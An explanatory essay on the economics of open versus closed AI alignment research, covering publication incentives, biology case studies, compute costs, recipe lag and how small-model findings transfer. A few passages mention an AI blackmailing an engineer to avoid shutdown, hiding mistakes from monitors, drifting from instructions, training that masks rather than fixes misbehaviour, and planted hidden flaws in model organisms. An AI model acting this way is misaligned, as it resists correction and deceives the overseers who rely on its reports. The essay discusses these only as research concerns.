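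A lab loses more by sharing techniques that also improve its product, as InstructGPT's training did. If secrecy about such a method is worth 8 to the lab instead of 3, s has to exceed 2. By this reasoning, companies will tend to publish narrow safety fixes and hold back the general methods that shape most of a model's behavior. Outsiders trying to build a well-behaved model of their own would need those general methods most.

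Forcing companies to publish could backfire, because they might stop funding some of the research. Suppose a technique costs a lab 10 to develop and is worth 12 to it, with 3 of the 12 coming from secrecy. If the lab had to publish, the technique would be worth 9 plus whatever the lab gained from safer competitors. Unless that gain was more than 1, the lab would not develop it.

Openness can also make early research more valuable, because somebody else is more likely to carry it forward. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, include both effects in a model of a project with two stages. The first stage is worth

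$$\Pi_1 = pA(\psi)\,(pV-\psi-w)-w$$

Here p is the chance that each stage succeeds, V is the value of the finished product, and w is a researcher's wage. Openness lets the second-stage researcher capture ψ that would otherwise go to the first-stage researcher, but it also raises A, the chance that a suitable person takes up the second stage.

If p is one half, V is 100 and w is 5, the first stage is worth 4 without openness and with a 40% chance of finding a successor. If openness costs the first researcher 10 but doubles that chance to 80%, the first stage is worth 9. If the chance rises only to 45%, the first stage is worth about 2.9. Whether openness discourages invention therefore depends partly on how many people are waiting to build on the result. A publicly funded lab faces a simpler choice because its income doesn't depend on keeping the result to itself.

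### Other reasons for companies to publish

Companies do pay for research that benefits others. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg examined their reasons in *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (2009). The inequality above leaves out several of their likely motives for publishing the results.

One reason a company might let its researchers publish is that it may be able to hire good people for less. In the model by Murray and colleagues, researchers at a company must sometimes follow the company's plan when they would prefer another, and they demand extra pay of (1 − α)z. Here α is the chance that the two plans coincide, and z is how much researchers dislike the work when they don't. The model concerns the choice of research direction, but a ban on publishing is a comparable loss of freedom.

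Publishing also builds a reputation for competence, which helps with customers and governments that can't inspect the models. Publishing can influence standards too. If other labs and regulators adopt a company's safety test, the company already knows how to run it and its competitors have to adapt.

A good paper serves all these purposes even if it omits the training data, intermediate checkpoints and failed experiments. These motives help explain why companies publish research, but they give companies little reason to release an open recipe.

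### What closure costs later research

Researchers may share their most promising work first, or their least promising, so a simple comparison of open and closed knowledge can mislead. Economists have found better evidence in biology, where access to some data and materials changed for reasons largely unrelated to their scientific promise. They compared later research on those data and materials with research on similar items whose access did not change. This method overstates the gain to research as a whole if scientists switched from other work to the newly opened material.

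Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the 1,682 human genes, out of 27,882 known, that the company Celera had sequenced before the public Human Genome Project did. Celera set the terms of access to each gene's data from 2001 until the public project released that gene in 2002 or 2003. Anyone could view the data and academics could use it for noncommercial research, but nobody could redistribute it, and companies needed a license for commercial discoveries.

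Celera's database was a club good. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although the data would soon be free. Craig Venter, who led Celera, recalled that three of them paid because they didn't want to wait, even though they knew "damn well" that anyone could have the data within two years.

By 2009 the average Celera gene had 1.2 publications on its links to traits and diseases, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. Part of this gap arose because the public project had chosen to start with some genes of known medical value, not because of Celera's terms.

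Williams dealt with this by comparing each Celera gene before and after its release, and by comparing the 1,047 genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. The number of earlier papers about a gene did not predict which year it became public. From all the tests, she concluded that Celera's terms had reduced later research and product development by roughly 20 to 30%. The genes released in 2003 soon attracted as many new papers each year as those released in 2002, but knowledge about them stayed about a year behind.

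Bargaining problems probably explain much of the loss. A company that negotiates a license before developing a test can still walk away. Once it has spent the money, its bargaining position is weak, and Williams found signs that Celera usually negotiated at this later point. Fear of a bad deal could then deter a company from doing the research. But her results don't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. Many observers credit its competition with speeding up the public project, which brought its target date forward from 2005 to 2003.

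A secret training recipe could hold back later research more than Celera's restrictions on its data did, because outsiders can't see the recipe at all. Delays could also do more harm because recipes go out of date quickly. A gene is still worth studying after a two-year delay, but by the time a public lab had spent two years rediscovering a company's technique, the field might have moved on. On the other hand, labs can often produce the same behavior in a model by another route, whereas a particular gene's sequence has no substitute.

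The engineered mice in the title of *Of Mice and Academics* are closer to a published paper that leaves out parts of its method. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on Cre-lox mice, in which scientists can switch a gene on or off in a chosen tissue, and Onco mice, which carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) describes how researchers had to obtain costly licenses and report their progress to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999, DuPont reached agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee.

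Murray and colleagues tracked citations to the papers that introduced 130 of these mice and to papers on 2,041 mice that the agreements did not cover. They allowed two years for new work to reach print. After that, annual citations to the papers on DuPont's mice were 30% higher than they would otherwise have been. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% later.

Most of the increase came from senior authors who had not cited the mouse before. Their citations rose 38%, according to Aghion's lecture slides on the study, *Économie de la science* (2016), while the 14% rise among those who had cited it was not statistically significant. The slides also show that the size of the immediate effect is less certain. When the team allowed citations to DuPont's mice to follow their own trend, the initial jump shrank to about 15% and was only weakly significant, although citations then grew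 about 5% a year faster than before.

The final version, *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), adds that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This is some reassurance that openness does not discourage invention. But the finding concerns scientists who make mice with DuPont's tools, and a company deciding whether to invent the next tool might behave differently.

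The papers describing these mice were always public, but researchers lacked cheap, unconditional access to the animals. A lab that publishes a method but withholds its data and checkpoints leaves readers in much the same position. The evidence mostly concerns academic science, though. About 97.5% of the citing papers had at least one author at a public institution, so the study can't show whether companies would make much use of an open recipe.

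In *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2011) studied what happens when an institution takes over the care of research materials. The American Type Culture Collection in Virginia authenticates and stores cells, microorganisms and other samples, and supplies them to researchers for a fee. It sometimes takes in a whole collection because the scientist in charge has left or the host institution has run short of money. These transfers have little to do with how useful any particular sample is.

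Even before these materials moved to the center, papers based on them drew nearly twice as many citations as similar papers, according to Furman and Stern's 2006 working paper. A simple comparison would therefore have overstated the center's effect. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports that citations rose by 57 to 135% after the materials arrived, based on the published study's comparison of 108 such papers with 108 others.

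Easier access probably contributed, since the working paper found a smaller gain for more expensive materials. Checking the materials probably helped too. From the 1960s to the 1990s, HeLa cells, which all descend from one cancer patient, contaminated dozens of supposedly different cell lines, so scientists could not always be sure what they were studying. Papers in lesser-known journals gained 116% and those in leading journals 70%, perhaps because researchers had been less willing to trust the lesser-known results. Furman and Stern estimate very roughly that such centers cut the cost per citation tenfold, and they suggest that expanding the centers might do more for science than funding more research projects.

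Of the three cases, this one most resembles a public-interest AI lab that maintains its recipes. Training data and code can contain unnoticed errors, just as a cell line can be mislabeled, and the Tülu team found errors in both data and code. Someone has to look for such errors and keep old code running. But files don't need freezers or shipping, so a lab that took over an existing open recipe would do little to improve access. Its contribution would have to come mostly from checking and upkeep.

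## What is leaving public view

The second premise in the case for public-interest labs is that alignment knowledge is becoming private. This can mean three things. Companies may stop publishing their methods. The methods may come to need so much compute that outsiders can't use them even when a paper explains every step. Or the people who understand the methods may move to companies that keep their work secret. These problems need different remedies, because forcing companies to publish would not give a university more chips, and a grant for chips would not bring back an engineer who has left.

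Each could be measured, at least in principle. The ideal measure of publication would be the share of its findings that a company publishes and how long it waits to publish them. Outsiders can't see the unpublished findings, so they count papers or score what companies disclose. For compute, they could compare what a current method needs with what a public lab can afford. For people, someone would have to follow researchers from job to job and record whether they could still publish.

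### What companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of just under 41, down from 58 in 2024 but up from 37 in 2023.

Some of the fall in scores comes from changes in the index. The team rewrote many of the 100 indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. In 2024, all 14 companies filled in a report for the index and made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, the team had to collect the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic and DeepSeek.

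New entrants can't explain why companies that had been scored before received lower scores this time. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2. AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024, did not do so in 2025.

The index only roughly measures whether outsiders can see a company's training recipe. Only a handful of indicators address this directly, such as whether a company describes its training stages, releases its training code, or explains its data well enough for others to recreate it. A company earns as much credit for disclosing its water use as for meeting one of these. Still, training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

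Counts of safety papers suggest the opposite. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 study, used an AI model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three major machine learning conferences.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% |
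| 2026 (two of the three conferences) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% |

Across all years, 457 of these papers were about alignment training. Most of the growth came from outside the established safety organizations and their funders. Those organizations and funders were involved in five of the nine papers in 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 whose full text was available in 2026. The count leaves out preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

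Companies are still writing papers. According to *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), AI preprints written only by company researchers rose from 822 in 2022 to 1,902 in 2024, and by about another 36% in 2025. Their share of all AI preprints stayed just under 6% from 2022 to 2024, though the institutions behind roughly 30% of the papers could not be identified.

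In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five leading AI companies with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They found some evidence that published AI research generally fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may have deliberately published less to protect its competitive position, and that it had also moved from pure research toward building its Gemini models.

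A fall in publishing at these companies matters more than an equal fall at universities, because company papers are cited more often. After dividing credit among co-authors, Strauss and colleagues counted 1,527 company papers on generative AI, with an average of 78 citations each, and 3,578 university papers, with an average of 22. The gap would have been wider if their data had included the InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations.

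Publication counts cannot show what a company withholds. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) sorted 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by title, and found that the safety share of Anthropic's output had fallen. The share could have fallen simply because Anthropic's product teams were publishing more. A reader replied in the paper's discussion that the important question was how much of the work on frontier language models concerned safety, and that companies published little of their work on those models.

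Sometimes a paper is missing because nobody has done the research, not because a company is keeping it secret. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, an earlier survey, identified three areas in which companies had published few papers and had little commercial reason to publish more. One was the study of models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave, and another was safety among multiple interacting AI systems. The conference count included only 5 papers on deliberately misbehaving models and 45 on multi-system safety.

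Outsiders are probably learning more about AI safety every year, but less about how any particular leading model came to behave as it does.

### What frontier labs still release

Some of what companies publish is directly useful to anyone training a model. *Teaching Claude Why*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, reported that training on examples close to its blackmail tests improved the test results but not the results of separate automated audits. Such training can hide a problem without fixing it, so a negative result like this can save another lab from a mistake it might never notice. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably did help, even though they looked nothing like the tests.

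The same month, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program released both a paper and code for a method. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pre-training and alignment training, in which a model is trained on artificial documents discussing its "model spec", a written account of how it should behave. Two models with identical alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed.

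Anthropic's constitution is the most complete statement of aims from a frontier lab in this period. The company uses it to generate training data and rank a model's responses (Azar, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Bloomberg, 2026). Anthropic also gave up nearly all its rights over the text, so other developers can use it to train their own models.

However, an outsider made the text public before Anthropic did. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values in late 2025. The document was not part of the instructions the model receives at the start of a conversation. Anthropic's Amanda Askell soon confirmed that the company had used it in training, and Anthropic published the official version in January. Anthropic might well have published it anyway, but for a while outsiders knew about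 an important part of its training method only through a leak.

These releases fit the incentives described earlier. They help other labs make safer models without disclosing how to build more capable ones. None includes the full mixture of post-training data or the tasks used in Claude's reinforcement learning.

Companies also disclose some information only to governments, outside evaluators or one another. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on this private disclosure. Such disclosure may help a regulator judge a model, but universities without access to the documents can't use them for training.

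### Methods that outsiders can't afford

Post-training used to take much less compute than pre-training. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, estimates that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% by the last quarter of 2026, while pre-training's share fell from 67% to 7%. Lambert (2026) presented these figures in a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. They are an outside firm's estimates, and those for later quarters are the least certain, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages.

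Other evidence points in the same direction. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came only from post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* gives as a reason that OpenAI got better returns from an extra dollar spent on post-training than on pre-training.

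Anthropic has also released some figures. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan attributed such gains to reinforcement learning.

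Total compute has been growing too. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling every year. Suppose the two companies' combined spending also tripled every year over the 2.75 years that the SemiAnalysis figures cover. Spending on post-training would then have grown by a factor of

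$$\frac{55}{5}\times 3^{2.75}\approx 226$$

No public lab's budget has grown nearly that fast. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia for open models and infrastructure. Anthropic was spending that much about every day and a half. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, expects the gap to widen. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026), he and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel discuss how Anthropic and OpenAI can outbid everyone else for chips because they earn more from using them.

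Reinforcement learning has become expensive partly because the tasks have become longer. Lambert's talk includes data from a day of training at Microsoft AI, in which models made a million attempts at various tasks. The median attempt took 7 minutes for mathematics and science problems, and 93 minutes and 249 turns (such as running a command and reading the result) for software engineering. When no program can check the answer, another AI model often has to grade it, which takes more compute. Safety measures also add to the cost. OpenAI put the compute needed to monitor its models' reasoning at about 20% of the compute being monitored.

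Alignment techniques can still be cheap, like the small set of advice conversations in *Teaching Claude Why*, but testing whether their effects survive a long run of reinforcement learning is expensive. A lab that couldn't afford to run Tülu 3's later training stages would have missed the fall in the model's safety score.

### Why unpublished experiments mean repeated work

A lab tries many mixtures of data, settings and methods before its final training run, and discards most of them. Ai2 estimates from internal research that "in some cases" 82% of a training effort goes to this exploratory work. Frontier companies seem to work similarly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* cites an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

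Suppose five labs each want to train a similar model, and each must spend 82 on exploration and 18 on the final run. If they all keep their work secret, they spend 500 in total. If one lab publishes everything and the other four can skip exploration, the total falls to 100 + 4 × 18 = 172.

The real saving would be smaller, because a setting that works for one base model may fail for another. If the other four labs still had to do half the exploration themselves, each would spend 59 and the total would be 336, still about a third less than if nobody had published.

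Publishing only the final recipe saves some compute, because other labs can use it to reproduce the model. But a lab that wants to improve the model won't know which obvious changes the first team tried and rejected, so it will probably try them again. Closed companies waste compute in the same way when they repeat each other's failed experiments.

Some repetition is useful, because a published failure can discourage others from trying an idea that would have worked with a different setting, as DPO eventually did.

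The 82% figure also needs some caution. Ai2 published it as an argument for open research while announcing its new publicly funded computers, and qualified it with "in some cases", so it isn't an average. It also covers a whole training effort, so the share for post-training alone could be higher or lower.

### Where the people are

The evidence about people is weaker. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that many senior scientists moved to closed companies just as interest in AI surged, which left room for him and a few others to become prominent. He also describes researchers who had wanted to be professors but now felt pressure to join a company for the money. He had just decided against doing so himself when he left Ai2. His account is informed, but it is limited to his own circle.

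*What holds AI safety together?* mapped co-authorship across 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that frontier labs mostly kept to themselves, while universities were at the center of the network. A small group of researchers with several affiliations connected the two, and many of them had switched between universities and companies mid-career. These are the people most likely to carry tacit knowledge out of a company. If they moved into companies and stayed there, universities would lose more than the number of people leaving suggests. But the map combines the whole decade, so it can't show whether this is happening.

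Company researchers still work with outsiders. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 papers in the conference count but led only 42 of them. On the rest, they were mostly co-authors or mentors on work led by outsiders, including people in fellowship programs. A graduate student who works with a DeepMind researcher for a few months may learn things the finished paper leaves out.

Counting the researchers who move from universities to companies would overstate the loss to public knowledge, because some of them continue to publish and teach. A better measure would also record what they are free to share.

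### Four months behind, or falling further behind

In September 2026, Mozilla put the best open-weight models about 4.4 months behind the best closed ones, and cited an Epoch AI estimate of about four months. But Lambert wrote that year, on leaving Ai2, that fully open post-training recipes were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and falling further behind.

The Mozilla figure is a performance lag, the time it takes for a model that anyone can download to match what a closed model could already do. Mozilla calculated it from measurements by the evaluation group METR of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete about half the time. For closed models this length was doubling every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months means that the best closed model can handle tasks about

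$$2^{4.4/5.5}\approx 1.74$$

times as long as the best open one. When a closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, an open model can manage tasks of about 7 hours. Open models were also improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months, so by this measure the gap was closing.

An average like this hides a lot of variation. On one test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41%. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring every generation of models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed.

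Lambert was describing a recipe lag, the time outsiders take to get a complete recipe for methods that frontier labs already use. The two lags can move in opposite directions because most of the strongest open-weight models come from companies with large budgets and private recipes. If one of these companies released a model that matched the best closed one, the performance lag would drop to zero, but the recipe lag wouldn't change. Wan and colleagues found that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30 on the transparency index, about 11 points below the average for all companies.

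Training on a stronger model's answers, as Ai2 did with GPT-4o, can also shorten the performance lag without shortening the recipe lag.

Nobody seems to track the recipe lag in months, but reasoning models give one example. OpenAI presented o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek described its method for R1 in January 2025. Ai2 released Olmo 3, with its full recipe for a reasoning model, in November 2025, 14 months after o1 and 10 months after R1. Lambert admits Ai2 reacted too slowly, and says it had hoped to release Olmo 3 that summer. The lag also depends on the technique, since Ai2 published its recipe for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards before R1 came out.

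Lambert has an interest in this question because a widening recipe gap is a good reason to fund Trillium Labs, his new nonprofit for post-training research, which he introduces in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026). He gives no figure for the gap that others could check. Mozilla advocates for open source, so it has some reason to prefer a small performance gap.

But Lambert also led some of the best open recipes, so he is unusually well placed to see what they lack, and his claim implies that his own past work has fallen behind. The rise in post-training compute and the move to training many specialist models make his claim more plausible. He is probably right that open recipes are falling behind, though nobody can yet say how large the gap is or how fast it is growing.

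Some of this knowledge was never public. Lambert lists six topics that open research has barely explored, including character training, how to build open environments for reinforcement learning, and how its results change with more compute. In his November talk, he said there had been large gaps in the open literature for years.

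## Whether work on small open models carries over to frontier models

The third premise in the case for public-interest labs is that findings from small models matter for the strongest ones. A result from a model of about 1 to 70 billion parameters has to hold on a far larger model, or a company has to be able to adapt it with only a few trial runs, without repeating the research.

A public lab can contribute a method that others apply to larger models, such as a way of training on preferences, or a measurement that stays accurate on larger models, such as a test for harmful answers. It can also train people, who may take useful skills to a frontier lab even if none of their small-model results hold for frontier models. Evidence that a lab has made one of these contributions is weak evidence that it has made the others.

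### How DPO spread

Direct preference optimization (DPO), developed at Stanford, is the best-documented case of a method moving from a university to companies. It worked well only after developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. Zephyr-Beta, with 7 billion parameters, used a lower rate in October 2023, and Tülu 2, with up to 70 billion, did so in November, so the fix worked across a tenfold difference in size.

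In July 2024, Meta used DPO to train Llama 3 models with up to 405 billion parameters. It ran six rounds of training, starting each from the best models so far. In each round, it trained a reward model, sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the best ones for supervised fine-tuning, and then applied DPO. According to Interconnects, Nvidia also used DPO in its smaller Nemotron models.

Meta could probably have found the right learning rate for DPO itself, so Hugging Face and Ai2 may have saved companies some months rather than made the method possible. Outsiders don't know whether closed companies such as OpenAI ever relied on DPO.

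DPO began to disappear from the leading published recipes with DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Developers now mostly use preferences as part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Lambert's explanation is that DPO corrects small flaws left by training on other models' answers, as Ai2 does, and that companies with more refined training data have fewer of these flaws. Timbers suspects that fashion played a part, because Nvidia included a traditional RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super and saw large gains. If Lambert is right, a method can be excellent for a small lab and nearly useless to a large one for reasons unrelated to model size.

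Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a less clear case. DeepSeek's V3 came out a month after Tülu 3 with a very similar recipe and more compute. DeepSeek can't have learned much from a paper that new, so the similarity doesn't show that the method spread from one lab to the other.

### What outsiders found with Olmo

Independent researchers have used Ai2's Olmo models mainly to measure how training changes behavior. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve checkpoints of the 7B Olmo 3 on two sets of harmful requests. The Instruct version answers directly, and the Think version reasons at length first. The table gives the paper's percentages of unsafe answers.

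| Test and version | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, Instruct | 39.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| SORRY-Bench, Think | 39.0 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| AILuminate, Instruct | 35.4 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| AILuminate, Think | 35.4 | 13.8 | 15.3 |

DPO, the training step between the last two columns, raised the rate of unsafe answers in both versions. Preference training had also lowered Tülu 3's safety score. Both recipes come from Ai2, so the cause could be DPO itself or something in Ai2's preference data.

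Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, traced part of the problem to pairs in the training data in which the preferred answer went along with a harmful request and the rejected answer discouraged it (Ai2, 2026). Olmo 3 learned from about 260,000 pairs, far too many to read. Before training, Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* uses the pairs to estimate which behaviors DPO will strengthen. The estimates accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model learned (R² = 0.9). The method also found a change that nobody would have tested for, a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

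In an earlier study, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire removed suspect pairs from the DPO data of the 7B Olmo 2 and retrained the model, which then complied with significantly fewer harmful requests. Those pairs are specific to Olmo, but a company could search its own preference data the same way without showing it to anyone.

Removing data works less well for other behaviors. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned the 7B Olmo 3 on 25,000 examples, about 1% of the full set. They scored every example for how much it seemed to encourage a behavior, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most behaviors, such as giving both sides of an argument or telling users their feelings are valid, this worked no better than removing examples at random. The model kept saying things like "your feelings are valid" even though only about 0.2%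 of the examples contained such wording.

The scoring methods were sound. Rosser and Lee also mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, and a model trained on the mix gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples an AI judge picked out reduced this to zero, while removing 6,000 at random reduced it only to 13.9%. They suspect the stubborn behaviors persisted because mid-training had already taught Olmo several assistant-like personas, and almost any fine-tuning brings one out. Even training on coding problems alone produced a politically liberal lean.

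Refusal was the exception. Filtering reduced it, training on coding problems didn't produce it, and adding the removed examples back restored it. This agrees with Goodfire's result and with the Tülu 3 experiment, in which leaving out the safety data mainly lowered the safety score. A public lab can therefore expect its refusal data to have a clear effect, while character traits probably depend on much more of the training. However, Rosser and Lee used a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, and full training might give different results.

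Other groups have traced a model's abilities to its pre-training text. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study of social reasoning, the ability to interpret people's beliefs, emotions and intentions. The team sorted 5.68 million documents into 576 combinations of topic and format, according to HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), and estimated how much each contributed to the 7B Olmo 3's answers. Making the model forget an influential topic, such as literature, hurt its social reasoning more than making it forget random material. The same pattern held in two other models with open data, but which documents mattered differed for each model. A general finding can therefore transfer without its details, at least between models of similar size.

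### What happens when the model gets bigger

Few open projects test one training recipe on models of several sizes. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) did so for agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. It applied the same reinforcement learning to four of Alibaba's Qwen models and measured the share of tasks they solved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on an easier version, Terminal-Bench Lite.

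| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1, before → after | Terminal-Bench Lite, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 1.9 → 5.3 | 7.1 → 18.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 15.5 → 24.6 | 33.6 → 54.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 20.5 → 29.6 | 49.4 → 65.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 43.6 → 43.9 | 74.2 → 77.4 |

The recipe clearly helped the three smaller models but did almost nothing for the largest on the harder test. Ivison and colleagues attribute this to the largest model coming from a newer and much better series, which left less to improve. Their explanation is plausible, and frontier labs are usually in the same situation, since their starting models have already had a lot of good training. A public recipe may fail to help such a model because the company has already taught it the same thing.

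The release was still useful to other researchers. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), which came out about two months later, credits it as "instrumental" to the work.

The evidence that measurements carry over to larger models is somewhat better. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, for example to judge whether a statement is true. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the error of a truth probe fell from 0.286 early in pre-training to 0.111 in the finished base model for the 7B Olmo 3, and from 0.177 to 0.072 for the 32B model. Post-training lowered the error further in both. The error thus changed in the same direction at both sizes, but the 32B model is still small by frontier standards.

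Some measurements of small models are less reliable. Safety researchers often train a small model to have a hidden flaw, then test whether their tools can find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that success depends heavily on how the flaw was introduced. Regenerating the training data by a different process made one flaw harder to find and changed which training methods made it easiest to detect. A tool that finds an artificial flaw in a small model may therefore miss a natural one in a large model.

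Models with the same score on a standard test can also respond very differently to further training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared two Olmo 2 checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of a set of mathematics problems. After training with rewards for correct answers, the earlier checkpoint solved at most 8.5% and the later one 55.0%. A lab that had tried this training only on the earlier checkpoint would have concluded that it barely worked.

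Small models can also mislead because they are harder to tune. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters to see whether the smaller ones could predict the larger ones' performance. They found no visible trend with 4 combinations of settings at each size, a rough trend with 64, and an accurate one with 256. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

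This helps public labs in one way, since a company should find their methods easier to tune than they did. It also means that a failure on a small model is weak evidence against a method unless the lab tried many settings, as the early history of DPO suggests. But Lourie and colleagues studied pre-training, and they expect research on data, where most alignment work happens, to need other techniques. They also cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of practical tasks improved predictably with scale.

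For character training, the main open evidence comes from models too similar in size to show a trend. *Open Character Training* (2025) gave 11 personas to models of 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters from three companies. The team wrote a short constitution for each persona, used DPO to train the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then fine-tuned the model on its own reflections about its character. The method worked with all three model families, which is encouraging, but each model started as a company's finished chat model that already had a character of its own.

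### Behaviors that small models don't show

Some misconduct requires a capable model. A model can't blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down unless it understands what the engineer's emails imply, and it can't hide a mistake from its monitors unless it knows roughly what they check. The 2B Qwen model solved under 2% of the harder terminal tasks before training, so it can't provide much evidence about how an agent behaves near the end of a long job.

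Task length is a related problem. Ivison and colleagues limited each training attempt to 64 uses of a tool. The median software engineering attempt at Microsoft AI took 249 turns, and Lambert gives a figure of 89 for web research. An agent has more chances to drift from its instructions in 249 turns than in 64, so a public lab could copy the training method exactly and still never see the behavior that most worries a frontier lab.

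Scale can also change which training recipe works best. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek's approach of putting reinforcement learning first would have helped much at Olmo's sizes of 7 to 32 billion parameters, though he thinks it has more potential on large models. A public lab that picks the best recipe for the models it can afford to train may therefore study one that frontier labs have stopped using.

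Large companies also get conflicting results. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, two leading Chinese models of early 2026, were both trained with a sampling temperature that changed during reinforcement learning. Temperature controls how varied a model's answers are. One team recommends lowering it during training, and the other recommends raising it. Some post-training findings apply only to the model they came from, whatever its size.

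### The 2026 recipe step by step

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced the specialist-and-merge recipe in January 2026. DeepSeek and Nvidia then adopted it with more specialists, and Lambert's November talk also lists the latest GPT models among its users. The merging step has the unwieldy name multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The recipe works as follows:

1. The lab gives a base model general supervised fine-tuning.
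2. It makes several copies and trains each in one field, usually with more fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. These become the teachers.
3. A general model, the student, writes its own answers to a mixture of prompts.
4. The lab sends each answer to the teacher for that field, which calculates how likely it would have been to choose each possible token at every point in the answer.
5. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Some labs then improve the teachers and repeat the merge.

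In the last step, training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{k(x)}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here π_θ is the student, k(x) is the teacher for prompt x, and y_{<t} is the part of the answer before token t. The formula heavily penalizes the student for assigning high probability to a token to which the teacher assigns low probability. The penalty is smaller when the student assigns low probability to one of several tokens that are likely under the teacher. Because the student gets feedback on its own answers, it learns to recover from its mistakes.

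Labs adopted the recipe because reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and tool use together eventually improves one skill while making another worse. It also suits large organizations, since each team can train its own specialist model. Meta had about 200 people in post-training by late 2024, while Lambert says Olmo 3's simple recipe was already near the limit of what Ai2 could organize.

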